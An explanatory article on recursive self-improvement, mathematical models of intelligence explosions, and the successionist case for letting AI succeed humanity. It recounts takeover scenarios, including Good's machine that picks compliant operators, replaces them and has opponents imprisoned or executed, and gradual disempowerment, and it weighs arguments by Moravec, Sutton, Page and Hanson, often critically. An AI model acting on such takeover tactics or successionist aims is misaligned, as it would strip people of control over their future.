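# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the case for rapid progress despite the risk of human disempowerment

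## What recursive self-improvement and human disempowerment mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to designing their successors. If the process runs fast enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives AI progress and advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future. It could result from an intelligence explosion or happen without one. Some people want AI to advance as fast as possible despite this risk, for very different reasons.

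### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

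People often quote Good only up to that point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces his full sentence, which goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still wanted the machine soon, and his article begins by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explained why a machine that designs better than people should be able to design something better than itself. A machine smarter than any person can design a machine smarter than the best one people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can be no smarter than the best one people can design, so it can design a machine smarter than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs.

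Chalmers then turned the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The third is that if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his cautious version, "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or active prevention. So even if the argument is sound, it does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen whatever people do.

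The argument is weakest on how much each generation adds. Suppose every machine is 10 percent more intelligent, on some scale, than the one that designed it. After twenty-five generations, intelligence has grown more than tenfold. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, every machine is still smarter than its designer, but none is more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the growth that an explosion needs is scientifically implausible. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and he acknowledges that people might question this.

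Good's idea is often presented alongside a separate one, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and human-level AI running on those computers does the work. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made a similar argument in 1985. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Physical limits would end the series of doublings, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near them.

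### From Vinge to the debate on fast takeoff

The worry that machines will surpass people is older than Good. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traced it back to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted people to destroy every machine, and to Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined that worry with Good's mechanism in a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would be useless beyond it. He thought Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

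Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated runaway self-improvement as a design problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default case a "seed AI", a single system designed to improve itself that goes on to become superintelligent. He thought such a system could have nearly absolute physical power over the world, so a great deal would depend on its goals. He advised programmers to plan as if they had to get those goals right the first time.

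The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a full design for a program that could rewrite itself safely, as judged by its own measure of success. A Gödel machine has a part that works on its task and a part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and the measure of success it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a candidate rewrite now would bring more success than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch, which may replace even the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the machine does not automatically accept the first small gain.

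A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and a real machine also has limited time and memory to search for proofs. Developers of present-day AI instead try a change and measure whether it helped, which is far more practical but doesn't guarantee that the change is useful.

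In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could improve one another, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds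 should be different.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too slow, because what matters is how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. He later developed the point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), arguing that farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI can put its gains back into its own hardware and algorithms. He left the size of the returns as an open problem, and the result could be anything from a "fizzle" to an "explosion" depending on the answer. Hanson was not persuaded, and in a later passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he compared the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. Engelbart's story does seem to be stronger evidence against high hopes for AI that only assists researchers than against high hopes for AI that does the inventing itself.

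### Degrees of self-improvement

Yudkowsky's seed AI can improve itself without people, but recent writers mostly use the term RSI more broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to cases ranging from humans still doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, likewise include any loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces systems that speed it up further. They attach no philosophical weight to the word "self", which refers only to the loop's structure, so a system that writes code for a different, later system counts.

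At the low end of this range, AI helps human researchers. For example, a researcher has an idea for a new training method, an AI system writes the code and finds bugs, and the researcher decides what the result means. Some of this is older than chatbots. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for better neural network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI help with chip design as weak loops of the same kind.

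At a higher level of automation, AI runs whole experiments. A person asks a question, and the system designs the test, writes the code, starts the training run and reports the results. The person then chooses the next question.

Full RSI needs no human work. An AI system decides what to try and builds its successor, which then does the same. In late 2026, AI assistance was routine at the leading companies and AI systems carried out some research tasks from start to finish, but full RSI did not exist.

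AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering work that AI systems do instead of people. A high share does not guarantee equally fast progress. If AI does nine tenths of the work but the project has to wait for people to finish the rest, people still limit the speed of progress. They can also still notice that something has gone wrong, so automating the last tenth could matter as much for human control as for speed.

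### Takeoff and alignment

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes many years. Older texts use different cutoffs. For example, Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length paper 
classifies "months or years" as slow and reserves "hard takeoff" for weeks or hours. A takeoff's speed is separate from when it starts, so a fast takeoff might begin decades from now and a slow one might already be under way.

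Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later dispute between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why the difference matters. In a slow takeoff, people would see the transformation coming before the situation became desperate. They could involve governments and test AI systems slightly below human ability, and they would not have to get everything right beforehand. According to the same account, a slow takeoff would probably also be muddled and hard to control, because it would happen through ordinary economic and political processes.

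Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or people at large intend. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which appears in the timeline by lukeprog, is an early depiction of alignment failure. Its machines are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they interfere with every aspect of life and lobotomise those who resist. The machines are capable and follow their directive, but it leaves out most of what their makers cared about. Developers' intentions can also differ from those of people at large, so a system could do exactly what its developer wants and still work against everyone else.

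### Extinction, takeover and gradual disempowerment

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish three outcomes. One is extinction, which means that no humans are left. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) depicts near-extinction, in which robots grow in power and intelligence and kill everyone except one person. Extinction could also happen without machines ruling, through a war between human governments fought with weapons that AI helped to design.

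In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes. Good described one in a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, replying to people who thought they could always switch the machine off. In his scenario, the machine recommends older men who do not worry about losing their jobs as its operators, then later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Most of humanity could survive such a takeover but would no longer be in charge.

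In gradual disempowerment, people lose control through decisions that may each look sensible, without any seizure of power. Institutions come to need people less and so serve them less. An author named Cade, also cited in lukeprog's timeline, described one route in 1966. A government that builds a superhuman adviser gets worse advice if it withholds information from it, but if it withholds nothing, it has virtually surrendered the nation to the machine's judgement. A government that refuses to build one risks domination by countries that did.

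Such a future might be comfortable. AI systems might run a country's companies, draft its laws and command its army, and do it well enough that everyone is healthy and rich. Elections would still take place, but neither voters nor ministers could follow the AI systems' choices any more, and people would have no means of changing course if they wanted to. People disagree about whether this would be a tragedy, but it would be disempowerment by definition, because the loss of control would be lasting. If people could take the decisions back, they would only have delegated them.

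The definition of RSI does not imply any of these outcomes. People could remain in charge under full RSI if the machines stayed docile in Good's sense. Gradual disempowerment could also progress far with AI that never improves itself.

### The main positions on rapid progress

Successionists think it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Their case depends on whether AI successors would have lives or values worth handing the future to. Others want speed because advanced AI might save people alive now from disease and ageing, and their case depends on how the lives lost to delay compare with the danger that delay removes. Some people expect faster AI research to lead to safe AI, which depends on whether AI systems can do reliable alignment work before they become dangerous. Others expect humans to stay in charge throughout, which depends on whether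 laws, markets and institutions could keep directing systems far more capable than people. Some think nobody can stop AI development, which depends on whether rival companies and governments could agree on limits and check that the others keep to them. Accelerationists, who want AI progress to go as fast as possible, may draw on several of these reasons at once. Their opponents expect a fast takeoff to take power from humans, and many of them favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. The opponents' case depends on whether people could keep control of systems that outgrow them within months.

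## How AI systems would improve their successors, and when progress speeds up

How quickly AI systems could surpass people depends equally on how much each round of self-improvement adds and how long each round takes. Most mathematical models focus on the size of the gains.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants to train its next model with less computation. One of its AI systems proposes a change to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. It writes the code, then trains some small models with the old optimiser and some with the new one. If the new optimiser gets equally good results with less computation, the system repeats the comparison on larger models.

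The larger trials matter because small ones can be misleading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It improves performance a great deal when developers train with a lot of computing power, but relatively little when they train with a small amount. A company that tested it only in tiny experiments might have dropped it.

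If the gain holds up, the company uses the new optimiser for a full training run. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. The company then tests the model's abilities and safety and puts copies of it to work on the next round of research. This makes the process recursive, because a model that the new optimiser helped to produce is now looking for an even better optimiser.

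Final training runs use a small part of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final runs, and the rest for training that did not feed directly into a public product. An AI system doing research could therefore save a lot of compute if it needed fewer experiments to find a good idea.

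In mid-2026, people still made some of the decisions in this loop. Anthropic's account of its own research, *When AI builds itself*, reports that the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but were much weaker at choosing goals. One of the company's regular tests is a small version of the loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs and times it, then tries again. People choose the goal and the measure of success in advance, whereas in a full loop the AI would also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

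Some gains are lost during the self-improvement process, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls the share that survives "operational closure". People can stay involved without lowering closure much if they check and adopt the AI's work quickly. Even a fully autonomous system can have low closure if its ideas keep failing their tests.

Slow steps also limit how much a project gains from speeding up the other steps, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it.

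### How long each kind of improvement takes

The fastest loop improves the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord says an AI system can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but he doubts that this loop would get far by itself. The model inside the scaffold stays the same, so it would probably soon run out of useful changes.

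Pretraining is much slower. A better pretraining method only helps once a company has trained a new model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Improving the same model repeatedly through post-training may avoid this delay, though nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

AI systems can also produce training data for their successors. For example, a model might attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and an automatic checker might keep the correct solutions for the next model to learn from. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level from games against itself. Training models repeatedly on unfiltered model output can make them worse. AI systems can also use some of what other systems write without being trained on it, for example by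 looking up a proof or running a new tool.

Developers can also use some better algorithms without training a new model. In AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. It has found faster ways of multiplying matrices, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. A company can use a faster calculation as soon as it has tested it, and then run more AI researchers on the same chips.

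Teams of AI systems might also improve themselves by dividing up work. If specialists finish a job with less compute, the team can use the compute it saves to run more specialists. Genewein and colleagues think today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, since the members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions.

Hardware is the slowest channel. AI can help design a better chip, but a factory has to make it, and building a new factory takes years. Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, to take decades. Most models of rapid self-improvement are therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive progress while the amount of compute stays fixed.

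### The standard model

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI, it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of compute. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive that labour is.

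The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.

β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

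growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology improves. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example that developers improved models by removing duplicated text from their training data, but they can only discover that trick once. Similarly, keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

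Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company that already has capable AI researchers could get 18 times as many by moving chips from other work or reducing the compute each one needs. The models therefore replace research labour, L, with C × A, where C is the compute available for AI researchers and A is their efficiency. Doubling either one doubles the research labour.

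Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million human researchers, though they say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI has enough compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a full working day, so 10 trillion tokens would cover about 20 million days of work. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more compute than today's systems. If OpenAI then found a way to generate tokens with half the compute, the same chips could run the equivalent of 40 million researchers.

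With C × A in place of L, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. More compute makes progress faster in all three cases, but compute alone can't turn a slowing loop into one that speeds up by itself.

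Researchers often express this condition as a single number, r, the returns to research effort. If research labour (L) and technology (A) both grow at steady rates, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles r = λ/β times whenever L doubles. In a fully automated loop, every doubling of A also doubles L. When r is above 1, this is more labour than is needed to double A again in the same time, so each doubling is faster than the last, whereas doublings slow down when r is below 1.

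Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but other values of his r are not comparable with published estimates of the ratio. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, his r is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

### A worked example

Suppose AI systems take over all research when software efficiency is tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.10 a year (the natural logarithm of 3). Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, so r is 2 and λ − β is 0.5.

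The growth rate now rises with the square root of efficiency, so it doubles each time efficiency quadruples. Solving the equation gives the growth rate after t years:

growth rate = 1.10 / (1 − 0.5 × 1.10 × t)

After about 1.6 years, the denominator has fallen to 0.1, growth is ten times as fast as at the start, and efficiency has risen a hundredfold. After about 1.8 years, the denominator reaches zero and efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

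If λ is 0.5 and β is 1 instead, then r is 0.5 and λ − β is −0.5. The minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, and the growth rate falls to half its starting value after about 1.8 years. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since full automation | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
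| 1.5 years | 32 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.8 years | 7,900 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | none (model has blown up) | 59,000 | 42 |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first year but then diverge widely, so small errors in measuring r can lead to very different forecasts. Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation with averages from uncertain historical data, which put λ − β at 0.39. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assumed, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

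Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes efficiency will become infinite, and that the date when the model predicts this is better understood as a date by which the model must have stopped describing reality. A model can still be useful if it fits well for a large part of the rise, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease that eventually runs out of people to infect.

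### Generation time

In August 2026, Ord pointed out a problem with the usual equations, which treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately made all the AI researchers more productive. Real loops move in steps, because a company trains a model and then uses it until the next one is ready. Ord calls the time that one turn of the loop takes the generation time.

His main result is a theorem about when a measure of progress can reach infinity by some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. There are two conditions, and both must hold:

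- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit in before that date.
- The gains must add up to an infinite total.

Even small gains can produce a singularity if the turns shorten quickly enough. Suppose the turns take 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on, which adds up to two years. If each turn adds just one unit to A, then A becomes infinite after two years. But if the turns take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each turn.

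In Solomonoff's example, AI designers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. This example meets both conditions, since the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to manufacture the new chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and every later one three months. After four years there have been only five doublings, so computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed rises sixteenfold every year. Doublings come eight times as often as they did at first, but this is ordinary exponential growth, so speed never becomes infinite.

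Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, since every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time. He suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth speeds up. Once generation times cannot shrink further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Eventually it levels off, because the systems reach the limits of their chips, algorithms or the data they can learn from. These limits might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

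Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose A starts at 1, and each turn adds the square of its current value. The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each turn takes a year, A stays finite in every later year. Under the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year.

Growth of this intermediate kind can occur in continuous models too. If dA/dt equals A × log A, then A grows as an exponential of an exponential but never reaches infinity. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they could build on one another's results. Continuous models need a rather special equation to produce this behaviour, but models with a minimum generation time produce it whenever the gain from a turn grows more than in proportion to A.

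In the worked example with r at 2, suppose the AI researchers stay the same for three months at a time, and then their more efficient successors replace them. Efficiency is about 42 times its starting level at 1.75 years, shortly before it becomes infinite in the continuous model. It is about 250 times the starting level at two years and about 19,000 times three months later. Efficiency never becomes infinite with these three-month steps, but progress would still speed up extremely fast until some other limit stopped it.

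An intelligence explosion doesn't require a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, a decade of progress would happen every year, and institutions might not be able to keep up.

A rising growth rate also doesn't show that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach an infinite value if the pattern continued. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later.

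Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delays using a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

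A reproduction number of 1.5 means the effect can grow by at most half in each cycle. However many researchers and chips a company added, it could not exceed that limit without shortening the cycle. The number tends to fall as the best ideas within one approach to AI run out, so a period of self-amplifying progress can end without anyone stopping it. A major scientific advance could start another.

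Burtsev's model also covers companies that learn from one another. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.6 at the same company and 0.5 at its rival in the next cycle. Each company's gains would shrink every cycle if it learned only from itself, but because the two also learn from each other, every gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1.1. Someone watching one company at a time could therefore miss the point at which the industry begins to speed itself up.

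### Before AI does all the research

The standard model assumes that AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and look for the point at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation doesn't guarantee it, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. It could also start before full automation if AI is already improving research enough.

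Their condition multiplies three numbers together:

- how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if their product is above 1. The first is close to r but includes compute as well as labour. The authors set it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

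They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Historical data suggest that tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to add at least 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

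The paper suggests that AI fell short of that threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, and the paper suggests the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also suggests that the gain per point is rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

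This result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is improving. The paper uses an estimate of threefold a year but also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent would be enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what companies need to measure than for determining whether the acceleration has begun.

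A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. Suppose training uses half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

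Progress might also speed up in some abilities and not in others. AI only needs to get better at AI research to keep the loop going. It could become far better at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at work where results are harder to check. Most of the economy might then change little at first, although a system built for AI research could discover a method that makes AI better at everything else.

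Revenue can also strengthen the loop: more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. This already happens within AI companies. It could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not, but it is slower than improving algorithms because it requires building chips and data centres.

### More labour or better researchers

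In the standard model, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers but doesn't make those researchers any more intelligent. Ord therefore thinks the model describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as a rough lower limit on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The same equation can describe gains in capability, but only with a further assumption. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which better training methods produce more capable models instead of cheaper ones. They assume that making a model twice as good has the same effect as having twice as many researchers, and they admit that this is questionable.

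Tadepalli argues against treating the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, as the standard model does. That model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, a huge number of mediocre AI researchers might never have the ideas that one excellent researcher would.

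His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which have to get done. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same amount of compute has to be divided among them. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two sets the pace.

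Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion even if people always do some of the work, as long as their share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough. When he fed historical data into it, an explosion happened in 49 percent of his simulations. When none happened, the reason was usually slow gains in efficiency. The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments or for training new models, so a shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model predicts.

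Even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord points out that performance may stop improving on other tasks, however much compute an AI system can use.

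## The view that AI should succeed humanity

An intelligence explosion could leave people with little control over the future. Successionists would accept that, and some would welcome it. They think the future matters because of the minds in it, and they don't think the best of those minds must be human.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch named the view successionism, a term that now covers two different views. Some successionists want AI systems to make the major decisions about the future while humans live on. Others think a world without humans could be as good as ours or better, provided the AI systems in it had lives worth living.

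Arguments for either hope tend to conflate three claims: that AI will succeed humanity, that this would be good, and that people should therefore hurry. A person could believe that succession is certain but bad, or that it would be good but should take five hundred years.

### Whether succession is bound to happen

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for AI succeeding humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes once carried nearly everything that passed between generations. Culture now carries a growing share, and Moravec expected machines to hold and extend that culture without human bodies. He compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as self-copying clay crystals and that organic molecules later took over because they copied themselves better. Moravec saw intelligent machines as our children because they would inherit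 our culture. He expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while humans, like ageing parents, would "silently fade away".

Moravec didn't think much would be lost if AI succeeded humanity. He described an operation in which a robot surgeon simulates a small part of a patient's brain, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original, and then removes the original tissue. The surgeon repeats this until a computer runs the whole mind. Moravec thought a person is a pattern and could survive a change of material, so the patient would live on among the machines.

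Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has a more compact argument. He set it out in September 2025 in Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
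- They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The argument includes no date, so it is as consistent with succession in 2035 as in 2500. His premise about world government describes the present, and it would have to stay true until the other steps are complete.

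The weakest step in Sutton's argument seems to be the one from intelligence to power. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, which supports his argument when the gap in intelligence is very wide. Among people, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not get to decide where it was dropped. To gain power, an AI system would also have to seek it, or its owners would have to benefit from handing it over.

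Sutton has not always relied on this step. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel in Toronto with Sutton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. Agüera y Arcas objected to talk of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, because he saw "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The objection is hard to accept as it stands, because humans wiped out the dodo and the great auk without setting out to do so. The panel also agreed that history contains many unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter, which would make "inevitable" too strong a word.

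Sutton also doesn't expect people to stop mattering. In 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab, a company formed to build AI agents that keep learning from their own experience. When the hosts of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right, he said he didn't think that was true at all, and that the world would become more interesting for humans.

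Robin Hanson, the economist who debated fast takeoff with Yudkowsky, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks people to imagine a far future without advanced AI, in which our descendants would still change their customs, their values and probably their bodies over thousands of years. We might find them as strange as a medieval monk would find us. In 2023 he argued that most fear of AI is therefore fear of the future in general. He counts AI systems that learn from human culture as descendants too, and sees no good reason to be so much more hostile to them than to biological descendants.

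Hanson is right that humanity's future would have brought change in any case. But only some of people's objections to AI successors also apply to distant human descendants. When values drift over a hundred generations, each generation raises the next and can argue with it. A fast takeoff would leave no time for that. Being related to our successors is not much comfort either. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

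Proving that succession will happen would not show that it is good. Its form and timing could still be open, and these may be nearly all that matters. People wear seat belts to avoid dying early, even though they know they will die eventually. Sutton partly agrees, and told Patel that possible successions could have good or bad outcomes.

### Why a successor might be better than us

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly believes it would be good for AI to succeed humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's account, Page thinks the outcome will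 almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them.

The charge of speciesism, or giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, has some force. If an AI system could suffer as a person does, running on silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its pain. But this shows only that its interests should count. People who reject racism don't conclude that one population should make way for another, and someone who rejects speciesism can likewise want humans and AI systems to share the future.

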